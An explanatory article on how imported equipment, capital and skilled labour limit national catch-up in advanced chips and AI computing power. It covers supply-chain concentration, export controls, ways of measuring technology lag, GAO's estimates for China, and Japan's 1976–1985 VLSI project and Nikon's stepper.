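# How imported equipment, money and skilled workers set the pace of national catch-up in advanced chips and computing power

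## What an advanced chip industry needs from abroad

Semiconductor catch-up is the process by which a country whose chip factories trail the world's best closes the gap. Japan did this between the 1970s and the mid-1980s, and South Korea and Taiwan followed. The Soviet Union tried for decades but stayed behind. China has run state chip programmes since 1990, and analysts still disagree about how far it has come. More recently, governments have also sought to own large amounts of computing power, in data centres full of the processors that companies use to train and run artificial intelligence, whether or not their countries can make those processors.

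A country trying to catch up in advanced chips needs machines, money and skilled workers. It usually gets them from abroad at first, and each takes time to obtain. At any point, a shortage of one of them may limit the pace of progress, and economists call that input the binding constraint. Until the shortage eases, adding more of the other inputs helps little. For example, if no supplier will sell a government a lithography machine, raising its budget from $10 billion to $11 billion will do little to speed up its chip industry.

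### From design to finished processor

A chip is a small piece of silicon that carries tiny electrical switches, called transistors, and the wiring between them. Engineers first design it in specialised software. Akimitsu (2026), an economist who measured how concentrated each link of the supply chain is, reports in *Artificial Intelligence* that three firms sell 74 percent of that software. Nvidia, AMD and Huawei design chips and leave the manufacturing to foundries, companies that make chips to other firms' designs. The largest foundry is TSMC in Taiwan, and the largest in China is SMIC. Intel both designs chips and makes them.

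A chip factory, or fab, starts with a wafer, a polished disc of very pure silicon that is 300 mm across in all advanced plants. A deposition machine lays a thin film of metal or insulator on the wafer, and a coating machine spreads a light-sensitive liquid, the photoresist, over the film. A lithography machine projects the pattern of one layer onto the resist. A developer then washes away the parts the light has altered, leaving a stencil, and an etching machine removes the film wherever the stencil does not cover it. Between rounds, other machines shoot charged atoms into the silicon to change how it conducts, heat the wafer, polish it flat, clean it and inspect it. The cycle then repeats for the next layer. MarketPublishers' *Global Semiconductor Processing Equipment Market Growth 2025-2031* sorts these machines into eight kinds, which together carry out hundreds of separate processes.

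At the end the fab tests each chip electrically, and workers cut the wafer apart and package the chips that work. For an ordinary chip, the package is little more than a protective case and some contacts. An AI processor spends much of its time fetching and storing numbers, so the packager mounts it beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and connects them with very dense wiring. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron sell HBM in quantity, and Akimitsu puts TSMC's share of this advanced packaging at 90 percent. *TSMC commits another $100 billion to Arizona* (Tom's Hardware, July 2026) described packaging capacity, more than wafer output, as the limit on the worldwide supply of AI processors.

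### Nodes and light

Chipmakers call each generation of manufacturing process a node and name it in nanometres, such as 28 nm, 7 nm or 2 nm. The number once corresponded to a measurable length on the chip, but it is now a label, and one company's 7 nm process may differ from another's. *Selling the Forges of the Future*, an October 2025 report by the US House Select Committee on the CCP, which wants tighter controls on China, classifies logic chips at 16/14 nm and below as advanced, those above 16 nm and up to 40 nm as "foundational", and those above 40 nm as legacy.

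Smaller transistors let a designer fit more of them on the same silicon and do the same computing with less electricity. Both matter a great deal for an AI processor, because it needs many transistors to do very many multiplications at once, and heat often limits its speed. A data centre with a fixed power supply therefore gets more computing out of chips from a newer node. The owner of older chips can buy more of them and wire them together, but then needs more electricity, silicon and HBM for the same computing.

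The size of the smallest features a fab can print depends mainly on the light it uses. The finest half-pitch (half the distance from one line to the next) that a single exposure can produce is roughly k × λ / NA, where λ is the wavelength, NA measures how wide a cone of light the lens gathers, and k is a process-dependent factor that cannot go below 0.25. Deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines for fine layers use 193 nm light. In immersion DUV, a film of water between the lens and the wafer raises NA to 1.35, which gives a limit of about 36 nm. Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5 nm light and mirrors in a vacuum, because glass and air absorb this light. With an NA of 0.33, their limit is about 10 nm. A fab without EUV can still print patterns finer than 36 nm by exposing one layer several times (multiple patterning), but this takes longer and lowers yield, the share of chips on a wafer that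 work.

### Who sells the machines

Five companies sell most chip equipment: ASML in the Netherlands, Tokyo Electron in Japan, and Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States. TechInsights' *Top IC Manufacturing Equipment Suppliers in 2025* puts the market at $136.2 billion that year, with ASML first at $27.5 billion. Equipment for single steps is even more concentrated. According to the research firm Envalith, Tokyo Electron has 91 percent of the market for machines that coat and develop resist. KLA leads in inspection and measurement by a wide margin, according to *Applied Materials Lost Share Across Key Semiconductor Equipment Markets in 2025* (Castellano, 2026), while deposition is the most open of the large segments.

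| Step | Main suppliers | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography, all kinds | ASML; Canon and Nikon (Japan) at older nodes | ASML about 83% | House Select Committee on the CCP |
| EUV lithography | ASML | 100% | Akimitsu |
| Coating and developing | Tokyo Electron | 91% in 2025 | Envalith |
| Etching | Lam Research, Tokyo Electron, Applied Materials | Tokyo Electron 23% of dry etching in 2025 | MarketPublishers; Envalith |
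| Deposition | Applied Materials, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron | Spread among several firms | House Select Committee on the CCP; Castellano |
| Inspection and measurement | KLA | Dominant | Castellano |

The House committee puts the five firms' combined share at 80 to 85 percent, based on their 2024 revenue of $97.5 billion in a market of $117.1 billion. Akimitsu puts it at 70 percent. The committee's revenue figure includes service contracts, so the lower estimate is probably closer for machines alone. By either estimate, three governments have a say over most of what a new fab must buy.

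Other inputs are about as concentrated. Five firms make 90 percent of silicon wafers. Akimitsu also puts Taiwan's share of leading-edge logic production at 92 percent, though that figure comes from a 2021 study and predates TSMC's Arizona plant. He compares markets using the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which is the sum of the squares of each supplier's percentage share. A market with one seller scores 10,000, and US antitrust agencies regard anything over 1,800 as highly concentrated. Design software scores 2,030, high-bandwidth memory 4,174, advanced packaging 8,100 and EUV lithography 10,000.

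A fab still depends on the toolmaker after it buys a machine. Pumps, seals, lasers and chamber linings wear out under round-the-clock use, and many replacements come only from the original supplier. The large toolmakers keep engineers at their customers' fabs to install machines, repair them and bring them back to specification. The House committee judges that a fab cut off from its toolmakers could not keep its existing lines commercially competitive. Yole Group's *Status of the Wafer Fab Equipment Industry 2026* (2026) finds service revenue still growing as the number of installed machines rises. Some software also needs a key from the vendor to run, and in December 2024 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security clarified its export controls on such keys.

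Chip toolmakers often buy half or more of their components from other firms. The German company Carl Zeiss SMT is the only source of ASML's lenses and mirrors, and ASML told its investors that without Zeiss it would effectively have to stop doing business. A country that tries to copy ASML's scanners therefore also has to learn to make optics like Zeiss's.

An input can be essential to chipmaking even if it accounts for little of a chip's cost. Akimitsu shows, for the minerals in AI hardware, that a 1 percent rise in an input's price raises the product's cost by 1 percent times the input's share of that cost. If gallium accounts for a thousandth of a chip's cost, doubling its price adds a tenth of a percent, but if nobody will sell any gallium, the chip can't be made. The same reasoning applies to a seal or a spare laser module, which is why fabs under threat of embargo stockpile parts. A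 stockpile's runway is how long it will last at the current rate of use.

### What a fab costs, and when

Tom's Hardware estimates that a 2 nm chip plant with a capacity of about 20,000 wafers a month costs $25 billion to $35 billion to build and equip, or $1.25 million to $1.75 million per wafer of monthly capacity. As a rough check, the Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026) lists $265 billion of TSMC commitments in Arizona for 12 chip and packaging facilities, an average of $22 billion each. Most of the money goes on equipment, according to a TechInsights analysis reported in Wccftech's *TSMC Arizona Facility Production Is Just 10% More Expensive Than Taiwan Facilities*. A country with enough money but no permission to buy the machines could therefore pay for buildings and staff without being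 able to make chips.

A chipmaker spends nearly all the money for a new plant before the first sale. It has to finish the shell and the cleanroom, order machines that have waiting lists, install and adjust them, run trial wafers, and persuade customers to test the samples. TSMC announced its Arizona project in 2020 and began production there in early 2025. The second building was complete in 2025, and Wikipedia's *TSMC Arizona* gives the company's date for volume production there, meaning steady output for customers at a usable yield, as the second half of 2027. TSMC needed this long even though it can buy any machine on the market. A newcomer that borrowed $30 billion at 5 percent would owe $1.5 billion a year in interest while it waited.

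TSMC can afford such sums because it funds new fabs with profits from older ones. Its 2026 capital budget is $60 billion to $64 billion (Fortune, 2026), and its profit for April to June alone was $22.35 billion, so three such quarters would cover the year's budget. A latecomer has no such income, so its money must come from the state, state-directed banks, or a richer parent company or foreign partner. That funding must continue because the leaders will have moved to another node by the time the first fab earns anything.

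### What engineers learn on a running line

A process engineer usually looks after one kind of step, such as etching a few particular layers, and writes a recipe that sets the gases, pressure, temperature, power and duration. The engineer runs trial wafers, measures the results, changes one setting and repeats the trial. Integration engineers make the steps fit together, since a film that is slightly too thick can spoil an etch many steps later. Equipment technicians keep the machines working consistently by replacing worn parts, cleaning chambers, recalibrating sensors and running test wafers before a machine goes back to work.

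Textbooks and machine manuals cover the principles, but much of what engineers need to know is specific to one production line. Two machines of the same model drift in different ways. A fault in an early layer may show up only at the final test, weeks or months later, and engineers have to trace it back through hundreds of steps. Some defects are so rare that nobody sees them until thousands of wafers have gone through. Engineers cannot learn these things while they wait for equipment, because only a running fab produces the information.

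Companies seldom publish yields, so the speed of learning is hard to document. In 2026 TrendForce relayed reports that Intel had raised the yield of its 18A process from 65 to as much as 85 percent on a line already in production. These second-hand figures deserve caution, though gains of that size on a new process are plausible. TSMC's own practice is better evidence. Digital Citizen's *TSMC Says US Chip Fabs Cost Up to Five Times More* describes how the company stabilises a new process in Taiwan before it considers moving it to another country. Staffing can still cause delays after that, and Tom's Hardware lists labour, visas and water among the limits on how fast TSMC can build in Arizona. City of Phoenix's *TSMC Announces Additional $100 Billion Investment in Arizona* describes new state and federal training schemes for chip workers there. A latecomer can shorten the learning by hiring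 people with years of experience on another company's line, and many have done so.

### Export controls

An export control is a law that requires sellers to get a government licence before sending listed goods, software or technical knowledge to certain countries or buyers. From 1949 to 1994, the United States, its NATO allies and Japan coordinated their controls against the Soviet bloc through CoCom, a committee in Paris. Its members kept common lists, and any member could block another's request for an exception. The much looser Wassenaar Arrangement replaced it in 1996. Its 42 members decide their own licences and cannot veto one another's sales. They agree on lists of weapons and of civilian goods with military uses, but any change to the lists needs the consent of every member, including Russia. Washington has therefore relied on its own law and on direct bargaining with the Netherlands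 and Japan for controls aimed at China.

In May 2019 the US Commerce Department put Huawei on its Entity List, the register of foreign organisations to which American firms may not ship without a licence. Foundries abroad could still make Huawei's chips, so in May 2020 the department applied the foreign direct product rule to the company. Under this rule, US export law covers a good made entirely outside the United States if it is the direct product of certain American technology or software, or of a plant whose essential equipment is itself such a product. In October 2022 the controls widened from named companies to China as a whole. They covered advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them, and barred Americans from helping advanced Chinese fabs without a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced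 Computing* (2024) added high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and two further direct product rules. According to Thompson Hine's *BIS Seeks to Further Strengthen Export Controls Targeting China's Advanced Semiconductor Industry*, one covers specified foreign-made equipment that the exporter knows is bound for China or certain other states, and the other covers equipment in deals that involve specially marked companies on the Entity List. These rules can reach almost any complex machine, because such machines contain chips made with American technology, but the equipment rule exempts 33 countries, including Japan and the Netherlands, which have issued controls of their own.

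## How the time to catch up is measured

A country can make chips that are ten years out of date and still buy the newest processors within months of their release. The claim that it is "five years behind" therefore means little without a stated measure, which could be the chips its fabs make, the machines it can import or the computing power it adds each year.

### Lag

The usual measure is the lag, the number of years since the leader first reached the level that the follower has now. If x is the follower's level at time t, and T(x) is the date on which the leader first reached x, then

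L(t) = t − T(x)

Suppose the leader began selling chips at a certain node in 2011 and a follower began in 2016. The follower's lag in 2016 is five years. If it then makes no progress, its lag grows by a year every year. To hold the lag steady, it must improve as fast as the leader did from the same level, and to shorten the lag it must improve faster. If the frontier doubles every two years, a follower four years behind is two doublings short. To catch up in eight years, it must double six times while the leader doubles four times, which means doubling every 16 months.

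CIA analysts described Soviet microelectronics in these terms, and most writing on China does too. The measured lag depends on what counts as a level, such as the size of the printed features or the speed of the finished chip, and on whether reaching it means producing a laboratory sample, making a first sale or starting volume production. The analyst has to use the same event for both countries. Comparing the follower's first sample with the leader's first year of volume production makes the lag look shorter than it is.

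A lag in years also says nothing about how much better the leader's chips are. Let the leader's performance grow by a factor g each year, so that at time t it is A × g^t, where A is the starting level. A follower with a lag of L years has what the leader had L years ago, A × g^(t−L). Dividing the leader's performance by the follower's gives

gap = g^L

If the follower is four years behind and the frontier doubles every two years, g is about 1.41 and the leader is 4 times ahead. If the frontier instead grows 2.5-fold a year, the same lag puts the leader about 39 times ahead. To keep the leader only 4 times ahead at that rate, the follower would have to cut its lag to about a year and a half.

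If g stays constant and the leader grows at a steady rate, the ratio between leader and follower stays the same but the difference between them grows. A leader at 100 units and a follower at 25 are 75 units apart. After two more doublings they are at 400 and 100, a difference of 300. If the leader speeds up, the ratio grows too. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks computing trends, forecasts that Huawei's processors will stay three to four years behind Nvidia's through 2030, while Nvidia's advantage per chip grows from about 7 times in 2026 to 17.5 times in 2027.

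Whether the years or the ratio matters more depends on the use. Weapons often need only a fixed level of performance. In 2002 the new American F-22 fighter relied on an Intel processor with 0.8-micron (800-nanometre) features, at least four generations older than the chips China could then make. Companies that compete to train the largest AI models care about the ratio.

### The American estimate of 2002

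The figure for the F-22 comes from the General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies for the US Congress. Its staff visited Chinese fabs and spoke to more than 170 people in companies, universities and governments. GAO's *Export Controls* (April 2002) concluded that China's lag behind the United States had shrunk from between seven and ten years in 1986 to two years or less, and from five generations to one or fewer. The table gives GAO's figures for the finest features each country could produce commercially, with the ratio between them added.

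| Year | China, microns | United States, microns | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 5 | 1 | 5.0 |
| 1994–95 | 3 | 0.35 | 8.6 |
| 1997 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 3.2 |
| 1999 | 0.35 | 0.18 | 1.9 |
| 2001–02 | 0.18 | 0.13 | 1.4 |

By ratio, China fell further behind between 1986 and the mid-1990s. All the catching up came afterwards, when foreign chipmakers were building fabs there.

The Defense Department disputed the estimate. Feature sizes shrink by a roughly constant proportion with each generation, so the department wanted GAO to plot them on a logarithmic scale, where equal distances represent equal ratios. On an ordinary scale, the gap between the two countries shrinks from 4 microns to 0.05 and nearly disappears, although the ratio only fell from 5 to 1.4. The objection was sound, and GAO used a logarithmic scale when it returned to the subject six years later.

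The department also cited a November 2001 press release in which SMIC, then a new company, put its process at 0.25 microns, while GAO had reported 0.18. According to GAO's table, American companies were making 0.25-micron chips in 1997 and 0.18-micron chips in 1999. Using 0.25 instead of 0.18 therefore raises China's lag in 2001 from about two years to about four. GAO kept its figure, which came from SMIC's managers. The state of the art in 2001 was also disputed. Industry considered it to be 0.13 microns, but an expert at the US Naval Research Laboratory put it at 0.18, so by his estimate China had no lag.

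Finally, the department cited a RAND Corporation study, which estimated that China was six to eight years behind and would probably catch up around 2008. GAO replied that RAND had used industry data from 1997. Since China's best feature size more than halved between 1997 and 1999, the old data could explain much of the disagreement. RAND's forecast was too optimistic. GAO's *Export Controls* (2008) found that China's most advanced company, SMIC, was making 65 nm chips when American companies were making 45 nm ones, which left it one generation, or one to two years, behind.

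### Imported machines

GAO's figures describe the capability of fabs in China, regardless of who owned them or where their machines came from. Of the eight newest large fabs in 2002, five were joint ventures with foreign companies, and foreign investors had paid for the other three. Taiwanese managers ran two of those three, SMIC and Grace. Chinese-made equipment was not good enough for any modern plant. The fall in feature size from 3 microns to 0.18 therefore mainly measured how fast foreign machines and process knowledge arrived.

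The dependence had barely eased by the time of the follow-up. Chipmakers in China spent about $1.6 billion on foreign equipment in 2006, nearly 97 percent of their equipment spending, and $56 million on domestic equipment. SMIC had installed some Chinese tools but was still testing them and did not use them to make chips for sale. No Chinese company could supply the lithography machines. For its next node, SMIC had licensed IBM's 45 nm process.

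To estimate what a country could do alone, an analyst has to use a different level in the formula, the finest node its fabs could sustain if foreign machines, parts and engineers stopped coming. The resulting lag is usually much longer. No one could have calculated it for China's advanced chips in 2008, because there was no domestic lithography machine to start from. A finished processor can also overstate what a country could make alone. Epoch AI cites a teardown of Huawei's leading AI processor of 2025 that found silicon from TSMC and memory from South Korea.

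Relying on imports does not by itself make a country backward. The United States also had no domestic maker of leading-edge lithography machines after 2001, when a Dutch company bought the last competitive one. But American chipmakers could still buy the machines, while a Chinese fab had to plan for the possibility of being refused.

### Samples and volume production

Three of the eight fabs in the 2002 estimate, including SMIC's, had made almost nothing in 2001, and the Defense Department also objected that GAO's table gave their planned output. GAO had counted what the machines could do after fine-tuning, though it acknowledged that pushing them to finer features lowers yield. In 2006 the trade association SEMI estimated that only about 7 percent of the chips made in China were within one generation of the frontier. Some 82 percent of the country's capacity was four to seven generations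 behind. These figures are compatible with a lag of one generation, because L depends only on the country's best process.

A sample is even weaker evidence, because a company can pick the one good chip out of thousands to show the press, whereas a customer has to pay for all the failures. The problem is worse for larger chips, which have more area in which a defect can fall. If defects fall at random with density D per unit of area, the share of working chips of area S is about e^(−D × S). Epoch AI calculates that if 70 percent of 137-square-millimetre chips work, 12 percent of 800-square-millimetre chips would work at the same defect density. A process may therefore be ready for phone chips while still being far too expensive for large AI processors.

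Analysts date three events for a new chip or machine: the working prototype, the first delivery to a customer and volume production. The intervals between them show where the time went. A long gap between prototype and first delivery points to unsolved engineering problems. After the first delivery, the customer still has to confirm that a chip machine works on its production line, as SMIC was doing with Chinese tools in 2008. Forecasters who try to date a Chinese EUV machine often use the intervals from ASML's history.

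Much of the second interval is spent waiting for results. In 2008, GAO estimated that making a chip took about two months, and Epoch AI allows five months between starting a wafer of high-bandwidth memory and finishing the AI processor that uses it. If engineers had to see the finished product before each correction, they would get six attempts a year in the first case and two or three in the second. Fabs shorten the wait by testing partly finished wafers and running several trials at once, but a fault that appears only in the final test still takes a full production cycle to find.

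### The longest chain of steps

Some of the work on a new fab can go on side by side. Builders can put up the cleanroom while a foreign government considers the export licence for a lithography machine, but nobody can install the machine before the cleanroom is ready and the machine has arrived. Each step therefore ends at

end = its own duration + the latest end among the steps it must wait for

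The invented timetable below applies this rule to a small plant, in months from the decision to build.

| Step | Duration | Must wait for | Starts | Ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build the cleanroom | 24 | Nothing | 0 | 24 |
| Train engineers | 15 | Nothing | 0 | 15 |
| Obtain the export licence | 9 | Nothing | 0 | 9 |
| Make and deliver the machines | 18 | Licence | 9 | 27 |
| Install and adjust them | 6 | Cleanroom, delivery | 27 | 33 |
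| Develop the process | 12 | Installation, training | 33 | 45 |
| Raise the yield | 9 | Process | 45 | 54 |

The durations add up to 93 months, but the plant reaches volume production after 54, because that is how long the longest chain of dependent steps takes. That chain consists of the licence, delivery, installation, process development and yield. It doesn't include construction, so a government that pays for night shifts to finish the cleanroom six months early would not bring production forward. Training could run 18 months late without delaying production.

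Delivering the machines six months sooner would save only three months, because they would then have to wait for the cleanroom. But a licence that takes a year longer delays the plant by a year, and if the government refuses the licence, the delay has no end date. Equipment is therefore the binding constraint in this example until the machines arrive.

Process development and yield work are on the longest chain of steps in every version of this timetable, so each month saved there makes the plant ready a month sooner. If the company hired engineers who had run a similar process elsewhere, and they cut development from 12 months to 5, the plant would be ready in month 47. In practice, engineers may have to order another machine after a process fails, and a step with months to spare can slip so far that it delays the rest of the project.

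### Access delay and foreign availability

For a state that buys chips or machines, the measure is instead access delay, the time between when unrestricted buyers could first get a product and when it reaches that state. If a product never arrives, such as an EUV machine in China, the delay keeps growing. The measure can mislead when quantities are small, because one smuggled processor ends the measured delay even though a data centre needs thousands.

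The delay also depends on whether another seller can supply the equipment. In 2001 SMIC ordered a machine from ETEC, a Californian company, to draw chip patterns on masks, the plates that lithography machines use to project those patterns onto wafers. The American export licence took so long that SMIC cancelled the order and bought a machine from Micronic in Sweden instead. The Commerce Department later approved a more advanced ETEC model.

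US law has a test for such cases, called foreign availability. BIS's *Foreign Availability Determination Procedures and Criteria*, part of the export rules of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), sets four conditions:

- The restricted country makes the item or can obtain it from a third country.
- The source is outside US jurisdiction.
- The quantity is large enough to make the American control ineffective. For a country such as China, that means enough to meet its military needs.
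- The quality is comparable in function, technical approach, performance, ease of maintenance and service life.

A company can request an assessment, for instance after BIS has refused it a licence. The Secretary of Commerce must decide within four months of its start. If all four conditions hold, the Secretary lifts the control or grants the licence, unless there is a foreign-policy reason to refuse. The President may keep the control on national-security grounds, but must then negotiate with the supplying governments to close off the other source. The procedure covers only controls imposed for national security.

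The test gives only a yes or a no, so it cannot show how many years a control adds, though a yes implies few or none. Officials have seldom used it on chip equipment. GAO found in 2002 that the government had not completed a study of such equipment since 1987. Companies told GAO that they had stopped requesting studies because the earlier one had taken several years and was out of date when it appeared. Commerce answered that a new study would probably not have ended the controls, since every producing country belonged to the Wassenaar Arrangement. By 2008 Commerce had still done no formal assessment, but it was using information about foreign suppliers in deciding what to control, and GAO accepted that as sufficient.

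A senior Commerce official told GAO in 2001 that the US practice was to use export controls to keep China at least two generations, or three to four years, behind the commercial frontier. No regulation mentioned this, and three departments denied that it was policy, although Commerce conceded in its comments that it had limited certain exports in this way. By GAO's figures, the practice had failed. Between fiscal years 1997 and 2000 the government refused only about half a percent, by value, of nearly $1.6 billion in licence applications for chip equipment and materials, and European and Japanese companies were selling China equally advanced machines.

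### Runway and output share

When access to imports stops, a fab's runway is the time its stockpile will last, which is the stock divided by the rate of use. A fab with 600 replacement seals that uses 25 a month has a runway of 24 months. If it opens more lines and uses 50 a month, the runway falls to 12 months. If a domestic supplier provides 10 a month while use stays at 25, the fab takes only 15 a month from its stock, which then lasts 40 months. A fab's overall runway is the shortest among the parts it cannot replace. The runway is most useful when compared with the timetable for a substitute, since a 24-month stock cannot cover a 54-month project. Some of a stockpile may also be unusable. Epoch AI expects China's stockpile of foreign high-bandwidth memory to run out in 2026, and most of Huawei's share is of a type that does not fit its newest processor.

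Analysts use output share to compare how much computing power countries produce, which none of these measures shows. They convert each chip into H100-equivalents by dividing its rated speed by that of Nvidia's H100, which first shipped in 2022. They multiply that figure by the number of chips made in a year, add the results for all models, and divide by the leader's total. A country that makes a million chips, each half as fast as an H100, produces 500,000 H100-equivalents. If the leader makes ten million chips, each twice as fast as an H100, the follower's share is 2.5 percent. The share falls whenever the leader's output grows faster than the follower's, even if the follower's doubles every year.

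By this method, Epoch AI estimates Huawei's 2026 output at less than 4 percent of Nvidia's, or around 1 percent if Huawei could use only Chinese-made memory. Rated speed leaves out software, networking and memory bandwidth (the rate at which a chip can fetch data from memory), and the choice of unit can change the result severalfold. For 2028, again with only Chinese-made memory, Epoch AI estimates about 1 percent by rated speed and 3.2 percent by memory bandwidth.

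## Japan, 1976–1985: making its own chip equipment

In the mid-1970s Japanese chipmakers could freely buy American machines, but they could find few good ones made at home. Foreign suppliers, most of them American, held 70 to 80 percent of the Japanese market for chip equipment around 1976 and about 50 percent in 1980, according to *From Imitation to Innovation* (Sakakibara, 1983), a study of the state research project that ran between those years. If the market doubled in that time, foreign suppliers' sales would still have grown by a third as their share fell from 75 to 50 percent.

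The later figures for lithography are clearer. *Benchmarking Semiconductor Lithography Equipment Development & Sourcing Practices Among Leading-Edge U.S. Manufacturers* (Pieczulewski, 1995) gives Japanese companies 38 percent of world sales in 1982 and 70 percent in 1989. American companies' sales fell only from $240 million to $215 million in those years, but the market nearly tripled, and Japanese companies took most of the growth.

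Dependence on American toolmakers had also kept Japanese chipmakers behind their American competitors, because a Japanese fab could adopt a new process only once an American company sold the machine for it.

### The scare over IBM

In 1974 word reached Tokyo that IBM was planning a new line of computers, the Future System, around memory chips that would each hold a million bits. Okuyama, president of the Japanese chip company Floadia, recalls that Japanese companies had just finished developing a 4K chip, which holds about 4,000 bits, and were starting on 16K. Each generation held four times as much as the last and took about three years, so they expected to reach a million bits around 1988. They feared an eight-year lag, because IBM was supposed to get there in 1980. IBM never brought the Future System to market.

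The ruling Liberal Democratic Party wanted the computer makers to work together. The Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) had already tried this in 1971 by sorting six companies into three pairs, but the partners had kept competing. MITI now doubted that a joint laboratory would work. The companies wanted subsidies without interference, but they gave in because they could not get the money any other way. The plan left out Oki Electric, which was in financial trouble, and consumer electronics makers such as Sony, Sharp and Matsushita.

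### The VLSI Technology Research Association

The association began work in March 1976 with five members: Fujitsu, Hitachi, Mitsubishi Electric, NEC and Toshiba. VLSI stands for very large-scale integration, which means packing ever more transistors onto one chip. Sakakibara puts the four-year budget at about 70 billion yen ($288 million), of which the government lent 30 billion without interest. METI, the ministry that succeeded MITI, puts the two amounts at 73 billion and 29 billion. The state supplied about 40 percent of the budget by either count.

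The companies had to repay the loans, so the subsidy was the interest they saved. If they repaid 30 billion yen after ten years and would otherwise have paid a bank 8 percent a year (both figures are invented), the subsidy was worth about 16 billion yen when the loan was made.

The joint laboratory occupied a wing of NEC's research centre in Kawasaki, a location that took the companies half a year to agree on. It had about 100 researchers, most of them on loan for the full four years. Yasuo Tarui, an engineer from MITI's own Electrotechnical Laboratory, ran the research and chose the staff himself, mainly young people with strong academic records. They formed six teams, each of which mixed people from several companies:

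| Team | Subject | Leader from |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lithography with electron beams | Hitachi |
| 2 | Lithography with X-rays | Fujitsu |
| 3 | Lithography with light | Toshiba |
| 4 | Silicon crystals | Electrotechnical Laboratory |
| 5 | Processing | Mitsubishi Electric |
| 6 | Testing and devices | NEC |

The joint laboratory handled only basic technology that all five companies needed. Two further laboratories did applied work, one for Fujitsu, Hitachi and Mitsubishi Electric and the other for NEC and Toshiba. The staff of these two laboratories stayed scattered among the companies and shared little with one another. Each company designed its own circuits and ran its own pilot line.

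Researchers in the joint laboratory were open rivals at first. Masato Nebashi, the retired MITI official who managed the association, said his method was to drink with them "as frequently as I could" and then fix what they complained about. Their own companies kept judging their performance, which eased their fear of being forgotten at home. The association filed more than 1,000 patent applications, about half of them from the joint laboratory. Tarui was pleased that 16 percent had inventors from different companies, though most involved only one company.

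By March 1980 the researchers had built electron-beam machines that drew lines of 1 micron or less, and had worked out how carbon and oxygen affect the quality of silicon. Tarui claimed that Japan had caught up with IBM, but he headed the laboratory and was not a neutral judge. The project's main technical bet was that optical machines would reach their limit and electron beams would replace them in the 1980s, but engineers kept improving optical machines and the change never became necessary (Sigurdson 2004, *VLSI Revisited*). The electron-beam machines proved useful for making masks (Semiconductor History Museum of Japan, *Impressive Achievements in Microfabrication Equipment*). The project's most valuable product was an optical machine ordered from an outside company.

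### The wafer stepper

Until the late 1970s, lithography machines exposed a whole wafer at once, at the pattern's actual size. This became harder as wafers grew and features shrank. A stepper instead projects the pattern of one small field, typically reduced tenfold, then moves the wafer and repeats. A speck of dust on the mask prints at a tenth of its size, and the machine can refocus for each field. Steppers are slower because they make dozens of exposures per wafer. The American company GCA launched its stepper in 1978 and, according to Sigurdson, had about 90 percent of the world market until the early 1980s.

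The VLSI association ordered a stepper from the camera maker Nikon two years before GCA launched its own. The dates below come from Nikon's *History*, the museum's *g-line stepper (reduction-projection exposure system)* and Pieczulewski.

| Year | Step | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1976 | Nikon starts work on the association's order | Nikon |
| 1978 | GCA launches its DSW4800; Nikon delivers a stepper to the association | Semiconductor History Museum of Japan |
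| 1980 | Nikon starts selling the NSR-1010G, which prints 1-micron features | Nikon |
| 1981 | Nikon has 20 percent of the Japanese stepper market | Pieczulewski |
| 1982 | Nikon completes a dedicated plant and ships its first machine to the United States | Nikon |
| 1983 | Canon launches a stepper | Pieczulewski |
| 1984 | Nikon has 60 percent of the Japanese market and GCA 30 percent | Pieczulewski |
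| 1985 | Nikon and GCA have nearly equal shares of the world stepper market | Pieczulewski |
| 1989 | Nikon has 38 percent of world lithography sales of all kinds, Canon 24 and GCA 9 | Pieczulewski |

Some accounts date Nikon's entry to 1981 and Canon's to 1984. Going by the dates above, Nikon took two years to build a prototype and two more to sell a commercial machine, which put it two years behind GCA. It then took about four years to overtake GCA in Japan.

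Nikon's first prototype was poor. According to an account in a 1991 US International Trade Commission report, quoted by Pieczulewski, Nikon's engineers had taken a GCA machine apart to learn how it worked. Japanese chipmakers then ran Nikon's stepper beside GCA's in a fab for three to four years and told Nikon what to fix. Meanwhile, GCA was losing goodwill. A former GCA executive recalled that Japanese customers complained of breakdowns and slow output, and that GCA thought a machine good enough for American fabs should satisfy them too.

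Nikon also made its own lenses, while GCA bought them from outside suppliers. Better lenses allowed Nikon and Canon to widen the exposure field from 10 mm square to 15 mm square, according to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *Japan Semiconductor Innovation 50*. That cuts the number of exposures needed to cover a 100 mm wafer from about 79 to 35, ignoring the wafer's edges.

Canon had been working on lithography machines since 1970. The association asked it to improve an older type, the projection aligner, and Canon did not have enough engineers to develop a stepper at the same time. The association's payment covered only a fifth to a quarter of Canon's development costs. The specification helped Canon more than the money, because Canon learned from it what five large customers wanted and could justify putting 30 engineers on the job. Canon and Nikon were not members of the association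 and did not share in its research results.

### Memory chips from 16K to 256K

The five companies applied their new process knowledge mainly to dynamic random-access memory (DRAM), a standard chip that every computer needed in large numbers. The usual account puts Japanese makers a year or two behind the Americans at 16K, level with them at 64K and ahead at 256K. This order is more certain than the length of the gaps, because companies announced chips long before they could supply them in volume. Market share is firmer evidence of the Japanese lead at 256K. Sigurdson reports that Japanese companies at one time supplied some 90 percent of the world's 256K chips, and he considers Japan's chip industry the most advanced in the world from 1984 to 1990. He attributes much of this to quality control, which raised yields, and to mass production, which lowered costs.

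### Who paid for the factories

Banks provided much of the money for the plants that made these chips, which the research budget did not cover. Large Japanese companies typically belonged to a group, or keiretsu, whose members held one another's shares and borrowed from the same main bank. NEC had close ties to the Sumitomo group, for example, and Toshiba to Mitsui. The main bank often owned shares in the borrower, knew its business well and was expected to organise a rescue if it got into trouble. Other banks therefore lent more readily, and a company could carry far more debt than an American chipmaker that relied on its profits and the stock market.

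Debt is cheaper than equity because lenders get paid first. Suppose banks charge 8 percent and shareholders expect 15 percent. A company that raises 70 percent of its money from banks needs a return of 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 15 = 10.1 percent on a new plant. One that borrows only 20 percent needs 13.6 percent. The first company can justify a plant that the second would reject, and can keep building in a downturn as long as its bank will wait for repayment.

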